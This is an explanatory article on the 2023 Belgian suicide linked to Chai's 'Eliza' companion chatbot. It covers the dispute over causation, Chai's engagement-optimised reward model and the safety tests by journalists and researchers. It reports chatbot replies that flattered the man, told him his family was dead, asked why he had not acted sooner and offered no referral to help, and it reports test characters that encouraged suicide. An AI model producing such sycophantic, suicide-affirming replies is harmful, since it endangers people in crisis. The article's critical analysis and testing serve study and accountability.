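# Chai Research, its founders and the 2023 Belgian chatbot suicide case

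## The app, the death and the dispute over its cause

Chai is a mobile app for talking to companion chatbots, which are designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user rather than for tasks. Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, makes it. The app became widely known through the death of a man in his thirties, who took his own life after six weeks of intense conversation with a Chai chatbot called Eliza. The French-language Belgian daily La Libre made the case public on 28 March 2023 in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, using the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the man and his widow. Claire believes that he would still be alive without the chatbot. The following week Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, objected that the available evidence was not enough to support that conclusion.

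### Chai and its characters

William Beauchamp, an economics graduate who ran an algorithmic trading firm, started building the app in Cambridge, England, in 2020. His sister worked on it with him, according to a company press release, Observer-Reporter's *CHAI*. Wikipedia's *Chai AI* dates the company to January 2021 and its move to Palo Alto to 2022, and lists Beauchamp as the only founder. But Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) quotes both Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan as co-founders, and De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) also calls Rialan a co-founder. Reporters at both outlets dealt with Rialan directly, so Chai probably had two founders.

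Beauchamp's first bots offered news and recipes, and hardly anyone used them. In a January 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, he recalled that his sister then wrote a therapist bot. The next day he found 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on the app. He concluded that people wanted conversation more than information, and later gave users tools to make their own bots.

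The bots ran on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A character is a personality that a written prompt gives to this model, so many characters can share one model. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, which two Belgian experts submitted to the authorities (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), describes how a user builds a character. The user chooses a name and writes a welcome message. A "memory" field holds lasting details, such as the character's style and its attitude to the user, and a prompt sets the scene or gives a sample of dialogue. The app then appears to send these settings to the model with every message, which keeps the replies in character. Users can also pick a ready-made character, such as Eliza, which was the default, or the "possessive girlfriend" that Vice found on offer.

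The model was GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released as an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. Chai fine-tuned it, which means training it further on chosen text to change how it responds. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Chai's researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues described user engagement as the priority.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was not involved in the case, although early headlines named it. On 29 March 2023, The Brussels Times corrected its earlier statement that OpenAI had developed the technology. La Libre's introduction refers to "ChatGPT technology", but an interview the newspaper published the same day, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), identifies the model correctly.

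### What La Libre reported

Claire's family reached La Libre through Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics of AI at Vlerick Business School. Claire's father had seen De Ketelaere on a VRT programme calling for more accountability from technology companies, and wrote to her about his son-in-law. De Ketelaere sat in on the newspaper's interview, which lasted about two hours. Claire said she wanted to shield her children from publicity and to spare other people what had happened to her husband.

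Claire dated the first signs of trouble to about two years before. Pierre was a researcher in the health sector and had begun a doctorate with his employer's encouragement. When his latest publication fell short of his hopes, he put the thesis aside and turned to climate change. He read everything he could find on it, including *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on economic and population growth, which he always kept at hand. In her account, the interest became an obsession. Pierre withdrew from his family into his reading. He no longer saw any human solution to global warming and put all his hope in technology and artificial intelligence. Over the same period he became very religious.

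He had also had an acute crisis about a year earlier, well before he found Eliza, and Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment. Claire remembered the psychiatrist telling her husband that he was "an original", which in French probably meant an eccentric.

Pierre's conversations with Eliza began six weeks before his death. He told his wife, Claire, that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she need not worry, and at first she paid little attention. He typed more and more frantically on his phone and laptop. Claire compared the chatbot to a drug that he took morning and evening and could no longer do without. She and her relatives learned what the exchanges contained only after his death, when they found them on his devices.

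La Libre and De Ketelaere both read these logs. De Ketelaere found the first exchanges ordinary. They dealt with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and how new technology might help. La Libre judged that the chatbot's replies agreed with Pierre's reasoning almost systematically, flattered him and never contradicted him. The replies then became stranger. When Pierre worried about what would happen to his wife and children, the chatbot replied that they were dead. In other messages, it wrote that he loved Eliza more than Claire, and that Eliza would stay with him forever.

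Claire said Pierre turned towards mysticism and raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through AI. He shared suicidal thoughts with the chatbot and it did not try to dissuade him, according to the English-language account in Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*. De Ketelaere said that the chat should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up, but that it carried on as if nothing had happened.

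La Libre also printed about a dozen short lines that it presented as the last exchange. The chatbot asked Pierre why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and then whether he still wanted to join it. Pierre wrote that he had been suicidal once before, after taking a Bible verse as a sign from Eliza. None of the chatbot's lines suggested that he wait, call someone or look for help.

That passage and a few isolated sentences are all that the article reproduced from six weeks of conversation. The excerpts have no dates or times, and Claire chose not to disclose when her husband died, so an outside reader cannot tell how the replies changed over the weeks or how long before the death the last exchange took place. It is also unclear which Eliza character Pierre used. Vice searched the app for the name and found several user-made characters with different personalities, and La Libre did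 not specify whether his was the default. Without that character's prompt, nobody outside the company can separate the model's own tendencies from what a person had written into the role.

The exact wording also calls for some caution, because most English readers know the La Libre and De Standaard articles through machine translations, which differ slightly. One version of a reply about living together has "in paradise" where another has "in heaven". Retellings changed the story more. According to the summary of *Incident 505* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, the chatbot "encouraged the man to commit suicide to improve the health of the planet". But in Claire's account the idea of a sacrifice came from Pierre, and De Standaard wrote only that the chatbot seemed to encourage him in it.

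### The case that the chatbot was decisive

Claire told La Libre that without Eliza, her husband would still be there, although she had worried about his mental state before the chats began. She had also pressed him to go to the emergency department. She said he was so isolated in his anxiety, and so intent on finding a way out, that he experienced Eliza as a breath of fresh air. By her account, the chatbot had an answer to every question and took the place of the people he had stopped confiding in.

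According to La Libre, a psychiatrist whom Pierre consulted from time to time had the same feeling and was very shocked to learn of the death. This is the only clinical opinion on the cause in any of the reports, and La Libre gave it second-hand, without quoting the psychiatrist or including any clinical reasoning. Belga's version refers to the psychiatrist "who treated her husband", which suggests closer contact than La Libre's does.

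Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, attributed the father's suicide to "an extremely strong emotional dependence" in comments to the newspaper Le Soir, which Vice translated. He added that the conversation history showed how few safeguards the chatbot had, since the exchanges had moved on to suicide in concrete terms. Dewitte later argued in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that companies often build their business on maximum emotional engagement and therefore on dependence. He listed dependency and incitement to suicide among the harms to expect from such products.

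The idea that people bond with chatbots long predates Chai. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly reflected users' own words back to them, yet users held long, deep conversations with it. Attributing understanding and feeling to a program has since been known as the ELIZA effect. Chai's characters did much more than repeat users' words. Vice contrasted Chai's Eliza character with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which their developers had trained not to present themselves as beings with emotions.

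Dewitte spoke as a lawyer, not a clinician. In April 2023 he and De Ketelaere took their complaint to the Belgian data protection authority, and a Belgian investigation of Chai followed in July 2024, as reported in The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024). He also helped bring a second complaint, under consumer law, whose wording on causation is milder than his remark to Le Soir. According to *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), interaction with the chatbot "contributed to a suicide" by encouraging suicidal thoughts and actions instead of directing the user to help.

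### Verheyden's objections

Verheyden covers the effects of social media and technology on society for VRT. He disclosed that his newsroom and the magazine Knack had known of the case weeks before La Libre reported it. He wrote that neither they nor other journalists had been able to examine the death and its link to the chatbot objectively.

Before a planned interview with Claire, VRT journalists sent background questions to an intermediary, an AI expert whom the family had contacted. They asked about the company behind the chatbot, and whether Pierre had psychological problems before he discovered Eliza, might have had a psychosis, or was taking psychotropic medication, which can itself affect behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and replied that the aim was not to examine the man's own case but to start a debate about safety systems, stricter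 legal classification and public education. VRT gave up the interview because it would not get its answers, and turned the story down. Verheyden added that by then its journalists were no longer welcome.

He argued that a direct link between the chats and the suicide was hard to prove because La Libre had printed only a very small part of six weeks of conversation. He thought the excerpt showed, if anything, that the chatbot had not stopped the man, and he wondered whether anyone should expect software to do that. He accepted that a chatbot could refer people to suicide prevention services, and that this safeguard was missing. He complained that others were pushing a story a little too simple for the available facts.

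His reading of the excerpt is too generous to the chatbot. Asking a suicidal man why he has not acted sooner and telling him that his family is dead both go beyond failing to stop him. But he is right about the selection of the material. La Libre chose a few striking lines from a log that only a handful of people have read, so readers cannot know how typical those lines were.

His questions about Pierre's health have had only partial answers. La Libre reported the emergency visit and occasional appointments with a psychiatrist, and De Standaard wrote that Pierre had "a history of psychological difficulties", without saying what they were. The press reports do not establish whether he had psychosis or took medication. Pierre took a Bible verse as a sign from the chatbot and offered it his life in exchange for saving the planet, which gave a journalist good reason to ask about psychosis. But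 a few translated lines are not enough for a diagnosis, and a psychiatrist who saw Pierre in person a year earlier had found nothing to treat. The refusal to answer is not evidence either way, because a family with two small children has ordinary reasons to keep a medical history private.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one: that the chatbot failed to help Pierre, that it made his condition worse, and that he would have lived without it. Verheyden's position is roughly to accept the first claim but doubt the other two.

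The claim that the chatbot failed to help Pierre is well supported. La Libre and De Ketelaere both reached that conclusion after reading the logs, the printed exchange supports it, and Verheyden, the most sceptical participant in the debate, does not dispute it. De Standaard's reporters also got no referral to a helpline when they raised suicide with a Chai character of their own, and the company added its suicide warning only after learning of the case. This evidence does not settle whether a referral would have changed anything for Pierre. The emergency department he had visited a year earlier had not treated him either.

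The chatbot probably made things worse, but the public evidence is limited. The published replies endorsed the fears of a frightened and isolated man, presented Eliza as a rival to his wife and offered him a shared existence in paradise when he was thinking about death. Claire also saw the conversations crowd out everything else in his life. But his climate anxiety, his withdrawal from the family and the emergency visit all came before Eliza, and his turn to religion may have too. Because his condition was already deteriorating, he might have leaned harder on any confidant he had, in which case his growing hours on the app were partly a symptom.

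A language model continues the text it receives, so a user who writes about sacrifice and salvation will tend to get replies about sacrifice and salvation. Where the chatbot seems to push Pierre, it may sometimes have been repeating his own ideas with approval. That would hardly excuse the product, since steady agreement can strengthen a belief that a friend or a doctor would have questioned. But the published lines are not enough to establish that the chatbot put the idea of suicide into his head. The full logs, with times, would make it possible to tell who introduced each idea.

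The claim that Pierre would have lived without the chatbot rests on the judgement of Claire and the psychiatrist. Claire's judgement deserves weight because she lived with him through both years of his decline and had seen him come through an earlier crisis that did not involve a chatbot. But that crisis also shows that he could reach a dangerous state without one. Nobody can observe how those six weeks would have gone without Eliza, so the family's certainty, however sincere, cannot be tested.

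Even if VRT had obtained evidence of mental illness, Claire could still have been right. A death can depend on several conditions, and a man made vulnerable by illness might still have survived without the chatbot. The missing medical history does limit how confident anyone can be. The consumer complaint's phrase, "contributed to", is easier to support because it requires only that the conversations played some part in the death.

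## What the founders said and how they trained the model

### The founders' defence

Chai's founders described their aims to several newsrooms in March 2023. De Standaard had sent Thomas Rialan a screenshot of a Chai character urging a reporter posing as a depressed user to commit suicide. Rialan answered that the bots were "meant to be friends", that the company had never intended to harm anyone, and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. Belga News Agency reported that Chai's founder gave La Libre a similar answer, but it did not specify which of the two founders.

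William Beauchamp told Vice that a company with millions of users sees "the entire spectrum of human behavior", and that Chai was trying to minimise harm while giving people a model "that they can love". He said some users had asked to marry their AI, and called it a tragedy when something bad happened to people with such strong attachments.

Together these remarks make a reasonable defence. Among millions of users some will be suicidal whatever the app does, so a single death is weak evidence that the app is dangerous. Many people may also get comfort from the attachment that alarmed Chai's critics. But a company that expects every kind of behaviour from its users must expect some to talk about suicide, and it can decide in advance how the chatbot should respond.

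The size of the team was a better excuse in 2023 than it is now. Beauchamp told Latent Space in 2025 that he had been the only investor in the early years and had put in perhaps £2 million. By July 2026 Chai had revenue of more than $100 million a year and still only about 15 staff, according to its press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026). The "millions of users" were probably everyone who had ever tried the app. Beauchamp gave Vice a figure of 5 million in 2023, but he recalled in 2025 that about 100,000 people a day were using it in late 2022 or early 2023.

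Rialan also said that EleutherAI, which made GPT-J, was not to blame. He told Vice that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. This is the most informative thing either founder said about responsibility, because he attributed the chatbot's emotional manner to decisions made at Chai, though he did not concede here that those decisions caused the death. His statement may slightly understate GPT-J's part, since the model had no training in how to handle a user in crisis, but Chai chose that model and released it to the public.

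### Beauchamp's later statements

In the 2025 interview Beauchamp said he thought people wanted AI companions because a chatbot replies at once, even at three in the morning, does not judge, and pays compliments more readily than people do. He said that TikTok and Instagram users feel they have wasted their time, whereas someone who talks to an AI takes part and feels no remorse afterwards. He added that users with eating disorders or depression had told the company that the chatbot helped them, and concluded that there was something "intrinsically healthy" about it. He put a typical session at 90 minutes and about 150 messages.

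He argued that such long sessions are not a sign of manipulation, because users can switch to a competitor in a minute and so stay only if the experience is good. This argument is convincing for entertainment, but less so for a user who has come to depend on one character, as Claire believed her husband had. The grateful messages are also a poor sample, since people the app had harmed would be less likely to write to the company.

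By 2026 Chai's public language had changed. In a February press release, Chai (2026) described its AI as "a compassionate lifeline for individuals in distress", but added that AI could not replace professional care. In the July release from PR Newswire, Beauchamp said the company wanted to delight its customers and protect their "long-term wellbeing". He did not mention Pierre's death. The release gives no measurements of wellbeing and still presents Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI".

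### How Chai measured engagement

Chai's paper on engagement came out in March 2023, the month La Libre reported the death, and both founders co-wrote it. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, and they use these as their two main measures.

Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages in a chat session. For m sessions, with n₁ user messages in the first, n₂ in the second and so on, it is:

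MCL = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) / m

Mean conversation length is the average number of messages per session, so three sessions of 4, 10 and 40 messages have a mean of 18. Retention on day X is the share of new users who chat with the bot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Chai cared most about day-30 retention, which takes a month to collect, so its researchers used conversation length for quick comparisons.

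According to the paper's appendix, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (more than 6,000) had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers left every conversation of more than 100 messages out of the mean, because a few very long chats can swing an average like this so much that it never settles, however many sessions are included. That was a sensible statistical choice, but it removed the heaviest users from the company's main measure. In the paper, the researchers did not examine who was having the conversations of more than 500 messages or how those people were doing.

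### From users' behaviour to the chatbot's replies

Chai trained the model in three stages, starting with a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels, screenplays and other literature. The company's researchers had found that ordinary conversation data made the replies bland.

In the second stage they trained a reward model, a smaller model that scores possible replies. They took the general plan from OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which paid annotators ranked replies so that the model would become more helpful, honest and harmless. Ranking is slow and expensive, and annotators find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. Chai took its labels from users' behaviour instead. In a conversation with L chatbot replies, the label y of reply number i is:

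y = 1 if i ≤ L − K

y = 0 if i > L − K

In words, the last K replies before the user stopped get a 0 and all earlier ones get a 1. Chai tried values of K from 1 to 8, and 2 worked best. The reward model was GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that in its smallest version is about a fiftieth the size of GPT-J. It read a reply together with the preceding text and learned to estimate the probability that the label was 1:

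R(reply) = P(y = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

The third stage took place in the app. GPT-J drafted four replies to each user message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

In an invented example, a user receives six replies from a character and then closes the app. With K = 2, replies 1 to 4 get a 1 and replies 5 and 6 get a 0, regardless of what they said or why the user left. The reward model learns from millions of such records. Later, another user writes that she has had a terrible day, and GPT-J generates four possible replies. The reward model gives 0.58 to a suggestion that she get some sleep, 0.64 to a joke, 0.71 to a line of sympathy and 0.83 to a question about who upset her. The app sends only the question, because the model estimates an 83% chance that at least two more messages from her will follow.

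Chai also tested a label based on the app's retry button, which lets a user discard a reply and ask for another. A reply got a 0 if the user had regenerated it and a 1 otherwise. Under a combined label, a reply got a 1 only if the user kept talking and had not regenerated it.

### What the live tests found

Chai tested the reward models on its own users. In the short tests, it randomly assigned users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model and compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours. In the retention tests, it followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

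A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations 51% longer. Using ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

The abstract gives a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain among the experiments in the body of the paper is 54%. Part of that came from replacing Chai's version of GPT-J with another version called Pygmalion. The text still contains placeholders such as "X%" and a note to add an explanation, so it was evidently an unfinished draft. The 70% may come from a test that the researchers never wrote up.

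The thirty-day experiment compared the three labels with the chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in every 100 new users had still been active after a month without the reward model, about 13 would have been active with the combined label. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the second and third results are too close to rank with confidence, but the first is clearly lower. The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, which suggests that keeping users in a chat and getting them to return are partly different skills.

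The researchers recorded conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes a measure of wellbeing. They did not ask users about mood, sleep or loneliness, and they did not look separately at users who seemed distressed. The star ratings are the closest thing to a measure of wellbeing, and 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. But each rating was for a single reply, and a user could like a reply without benefiting from it.

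### Does this training favour agreement?

La Libre wrote that Eliza behaved as if someone had programmed it to reinforce Pierre's convictions and moods. In an April 2025 letter to Beauchamp, published by Senator Padilla's office (2025), two US senators made a similar claim about companion chatbots in general. They wrote that "sycophantic and agreeable responses" had helped to create dangerous levels of attachment, but cited no research for this.

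The labels do give the inference some support. Suppose a chatbot persuades a distressed man to put down his phone and wake his wife. If he does so at once, the conversation ends and the reply gets a 0, whereas a reply that kept him typing would get a 1. The reward model cannot distinguish a good ending from a bad one, so on this point the incentive works against the user's interest. The retry label may push more directly towards agreement, because a user can discard an unwelcome answer with one tap and the reward model then learns to score similar answers lower. Beauchamp's remark that people love compliments from an AI suggests that they would keep flattering replies.

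But a good argument can keep someone talking as well as flattery can. Beauchamp said that one popular category of character was the bully, because people "love to fight". The reward model could choose only among four drafts, so if all four went along with a user's despair, the user would still see one of them. In the version that Chai settled on, the reward model read only the last 256 tokens of a chat, roughly 200 words, so it could not have tracked a decline over several weeks. Even without a reward model, GPT-J would have tended to follow the user's lead.

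A 2025 review of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times described its evidence as "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had studied such harms systematically. An opinion article in the same publication that November criticized OpenAI and argued that a safe chatbot would need "less engagement and sycophancy" and would therefore make less money. Neither article tested how training for engagement affects a model's replies.

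A researcher could test fairly simply whether the training encouraged the chatbot to agree with users, by giving it the same messages from a distressed user with the reward model switched on and off and counting how often it endorsed a dangerous belief. Irvine and colleagues announced that they were releasing their models and anonymised conversations, so people outside the company could have tried this. The training probably discouraged replies that end a conversation. It plausibly encouraged agreement too, but that is unproven without such a test.

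It is also uncertain whether Pierre's chats ran on this system, because Chai was running different versions for different groups of users, including some with no reward model. The founders told Vice that they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means changing the language model. The method in the paper leaves GPT-J unchanged and only selects among its replies, and the researchers called it a first step towards reinforcement learning. The live product may therefore have moved beyond this method by the time Pierre used it. Rialan's comment about optimising for emotion and engagement makes it probable that Pierre talked to a model Chai had tuned for them, but it doesn't show which version.

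### De Ketelaere's criticism

De Ketelaere, who had read Pierre's chat logs, mainly blamed the way companies release chatbots. In her interview with Lovens, she compared chatbots to medicines, which manufacturers have to test for side effects before selling. She said chatbot developers did the opposite because they were competing to be first. She complained that outsiders did not even know what data had gone into Chai's model or where the company kept its users' conversations.

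The engagement paper makes her criticism more precise. Chai constantly ran large tests, with careful control groups, to measure whether changes to its chatbot kept people talking, but the paper reports no equivalent test of whether a change left them better or worse off. The Belgian consumer complaint of June 2023, *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp*, cited European guidelines that expect manufacturers to assess risks before marketing a product, and expressed "strong doubts" that Chai had done so. The complainants inferred this from the harms reported in the news and had no internal documents. They also acknowledged that no safety standard for AI chatbots existed at the time.

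The comparison with medicines sets a high standard for a small software company. A trial would need a huge number of participants to detect an effect on suicide, and few products of any kind go through one. But a basic check would have cost almost nothing. De Standaard's reporters found the problem by trying the app. In July 2026 Beauchamp told PR Newswire that every round of safety work at Chai now starts with staff trying to get past the app's protections, a practice known as red teaming. A few hours of red teaming before Pierre began his conversations would probably have exposed the fault.

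### Was someone manipulating Pierre through the bot?

De Ketelaere also suggested to Lovens that somebody had been "having fun with Pierre" through the chatbot. She based this on the style of some replies, which contained exclamation marks and phrases such as "Work sucks". She looked through online discussions among people who made Chai characters and found one who called himself "Pervert Bully". She also learned from these discussions that the developers were not allowed to type replies live, but could insert samples of human dialogue in advance.

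Live manipulation is unlikely, given what is known about the app. A character's maker set it up in advance, and the language model then produced the replies. The model had learned from novels and screenplays in which people use casual, emotional phrases, so it could produce them without a human author. It could also produce Eliza's claim to remember earlier conversations, which De Ketelaere called a lie, because characters in fiction remember things and a model that imitates them will write as if it does too. The unpleasant nickname fits Beauchamp's account of bullies as a popular type of character. De Ketelaere also spoke of the "dark web", although Chai was an ordinary app in the Apple and Android stores.

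Beauchamp told Latent Space that the first version of the platform let outside programmers submit bots as Python scripts, which would have given them more control than a prompt does. This leaves a little room for doubt, but no published evidence indicates that Pierre's Eliza was a bot of this kind.

A milder version of her suggestion is more credible. Whoever wrote Eliza's prompt could have made the character jealous, mystical or possessive without knowing that Pierre existed. If Pierre was talking to the default Eliza, that person probably worked for Chai. If he was talking to a copy made by another user, that user helped shape the character, but Chai still supplied the model and decided which of its replies to send.

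## The suicide warning of 2023 and the tests of it

Chai's most visible response to the death was the suicide warning, a short text that appears beneath a chat mentioning suicide and links to a helpline. William Beauchamp told Vice that the team had worked on it around the clock from "the second we heard about this". He said the app would now show the text under anything unsafe, "in the exact same way that Twitter or Instagram does". The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* (2023) gives the wording Chai described to La Libre: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

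### A notice under an unchanged reply

Adding a notice is simple: the app checks the chat for a mention of suicide and displays a fixed text below the character's reply, which stays the same. Changing the reply takes more work. Chai could discard drafts that a classifier (a model that sorts messages into categories) marks as dangerous, send a prepared answer instead, or retrain the language model. With a notice alone, a user could see a helpline number directly below a message that encouraged him to die. Chai never described feeding the notice back to the language model, so it probably would not affect the next reply.

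Beauchamp sent Vice a sample image in which a user asked a character called Emiko what it thought of suicide. Emiko replied, "It's pretty bad if you ask me," and a hotline notice appeared with the reply. This was an easy case, because the user had asked for an opinion and had not expressed a wish to die. The image shows that the notice existed, but not what a character would write to someone in danger.

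The comparison with social networks is fair as a minimum standard. De Standaard had itself complained that Chai lacked the referral most of them offer. But Chai had more control over the harmful text than a social network usually has, because its own model writes the replies, while posts on Twitter and Instagram come mainly from other users.

There were still good reasons to start with a notice. A small team can add one in days, and users can't change its fixed wording through conversation. It also leaves the conversation open, which may matter to someone who has confided in no one else and could take a sudden cut-off as a rejection. Mieke De Ketelaere had told Lovens that the chat should have stopped or warned Pierre at the word "suicide", and a working notice would have provided that warning.

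Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, counting a reply as harmful even if the chatbot offered help in the same message. By this standard, Chai's notice could improve what a user saw without making the reply above it any safer. They also found that a chatbot could recognise a crisis and still respond badly. The general-purpose chatbot Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of test conversations, yet 82.5% contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

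### When the warning reached users

De Standaard's reporters sent Thomas Rialan their screenshot of a harmful exchange "at the end of last week", that is, a few days before La Libre published its story on Tuesday 28 March 2023. A few days later Rialan sent back a screenshot meant to prove that Chai's characters had been showing a warning since Monday, 27 March. Only one of the two English translations of De Standaard's article includes the word "Monday". The other, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, which a reader posted online the day the article came out, says only that the characters "now" give a warning.

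Other reports from that week roughly fit the Monday date. Belga News Agency, summarising La Libre's coverage, wrote that people who expressed suicidal thoughts now received a message directing them to prevention services. Beauchamp also described the feature in the present tense in the Vice article, which AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* (2023) dates to 30 March. But the founders later told the news site Insider, which tested the app on 4 April, that the feature was reaching all users "today".

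A gradual release would explain most of this. Chai regularly ran different versions of its chatbot for different groups of users, so it may have switched the warning on for some people on 27 March and for the rest about a week later. If so, Rialan's message to De Standaard was true but incomplete, and Beauchamp told Vice too early that the text would appear when "anyone" raised an unsafe subject.

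It is also unclear what prompted the change. Beauchamp attributed it to news of the death. The link to the founder's response in La Libre's main article is dated 28 March, so the company knew of the case by then at the latest. But De Standaard's screenshot, which showed the same fault in a case where no one had died, had reached Rialan days earlier and may have prompted the change instead. Either way, Chai acted within days of hearing from journalists, and the change was small enough that it could have made it much sooner.

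### What reporters found

De Standaard's test came before the warning. Its reporters downloaded the app, created a character named Shirley, and wrote to it posing as a depressed person. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, but soon encouraged suicide. The app raised no alarm and gave no referral in this conversation or in an earlier one about suicide. The reporters noticed that the app kept urging them to buy a subscription for €14 a month, and that it filtered sexually explicit content, although users could turn the filter off. So Chai could already screen messages and interrupt users with its own text, but it had not used these abilities in conversations about suicide.

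The reporters had chosen Shirley's personality, and the article does not include the settings they used. They also went along with a bad suggestion from the character, which probably influenced its later replies. But a person in despair might do the same, so this was a realistic way to test the app.

Vice tried the app around 30 March, after the company had announced the warning, and found that it would still produce very harmful content when a reporter explicitly asked for help with suicide. Vice did not report whether the warning appeared under the replies, so the test does not show how reliably it worked.

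Insider ran two tests on 4 April. In one, the warning appeared on about one in three prompts about suicide. In the other, Eliza and another character gave harmful replies. A gradual release alone is hard to square with the one-in-three rate, because if Chai was switching the feature on user by user, a single account should have shown the warning every time or never. An account that showed it only sometimes probably had the feature, in which case the check was missing most of the messages it should have caught.

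The figure of one in three is very rough. One warning in three prompts would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten warnings in thirty prompts would narrow the range to between 17% and 53%. Either result would show that the warning did not always appear, which matters more for a safety feature than the exact rate.

The harmful replies need a similar reading. One example is enough to prove that the app could encourage suicide, but it cannot show how often it did so. That three newsrooms all found harmful replies suggests that such replies were not extremely rare. Suppose a test conversation had a 1% chance of producing one, and each newsroom held five conversations. The chance that all three would find a harmful reply is then:

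(1 − 0.99⁵)³ ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 8,500. The true chance was probably well above 1% for the kind of messages the reporters sent. But a newsroom that found no failures would have had less reason to publish, so the published tests may be a biased selection. The reporters were also looking for failures, so their results do not give a failure rate for ordinary users, or even for all users in distress.

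Larger studies of other products indicate how to measure such a rate. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and more than half of the responses were unhelpful or risky. Liao and colleagues simulated whole conversations. They had a language model play six people, each at two stages of a suicidal crisis, and hold ten conversations per person at each stage with each of eight chatbot versions. Another model scored the resulting 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, for harmful and protective behaviour. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots.

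That study did not include Chai, and Chai's 2023 model was much older than any of the systems tested, so the figures cannot be used as a measurement of Chai. Unlike the press tests, the study used a fixed set of users, repeated trials and the same scoring for every product.

All three newsrooms raised suicide openly, which should be the easiest case to detect. In tests by the company mpathic, reported in Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026), six major AI models struggled with indirect signs of suicide risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of research on young users, found that chatbots had become much better at responding to direct statements but still had serious problems detecting risk. Pierre's last published exchange with Eliza mentions suicide directly, so a working warning would probably have appeared then, though it might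 not have appeared when he wrote about sacrificing himself for the planet.

### Do users stay with a safer chatbot?

Chai published two papers on safety in the months after the death. Neither mentions Pierre, Eliza or the suicide warning. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, April 2023) examined whether moderation makes a chatbot less enjoyable. Both founders were among its authors. Like the company's engagement paper, it used 30-day retention as a measure of enjoyment.

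The researchers made the model safer by running its training text through OpenAI's moderation tool and removing anything flagged as hateful, sexual or violent. Their list of flagged categories does not include self-harm, although Chai's later paper names it as one of those the tool detects. The omission may be a mistake in the write-up. If the list is accurate, the filter did not target the kind of content that had caused the scandal.

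They then scored 10,000 replies from each model with a different classifier, toxic-bert, which estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. If G(yₙ) is that probability for reply number n, the safety score over N replies is:

S = 1 − [G(y₁) + G(y₂) + … + G(y_N)] / N

The score is an average probability, so 70% does not mean that 70 replies in every 100 were safe. Toxic-bert checks for toxic language such as insults, threats and obscenity, and could easily give a good score to a gentle reply that agreed with a user's wish to die.

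Chai assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of its chatbot. The app lets people rewrite a character's replies, and some of the versions learned from these edits.

| Version | Safety score | 30-day retention compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J trained on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Trained further on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, with unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
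| Trained on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All users' edits, plus a filter in the live app | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that moderation can improve the user's experience, up to a point. The best evidence for this is in the last two rows, which differ only in the live filter. The filtered version retained 5.4% more users. But the safest model retained 5.5% fewer users than the one trained on all the edits, so the experiment does not establish a general rule about safety and retention. The paper gives no group sizes or margins of error. If the margins were similar to the 4.5 points in the engagement paper, chance could account for much of either difference.

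The researchers also placed the best level of safety between 62.2% and 70.2%, but they tested no version that scored between those figures, and the version with the highest retention scored 62.2%. A user who has become dependent on a character also counts as a success when the measure is retention.

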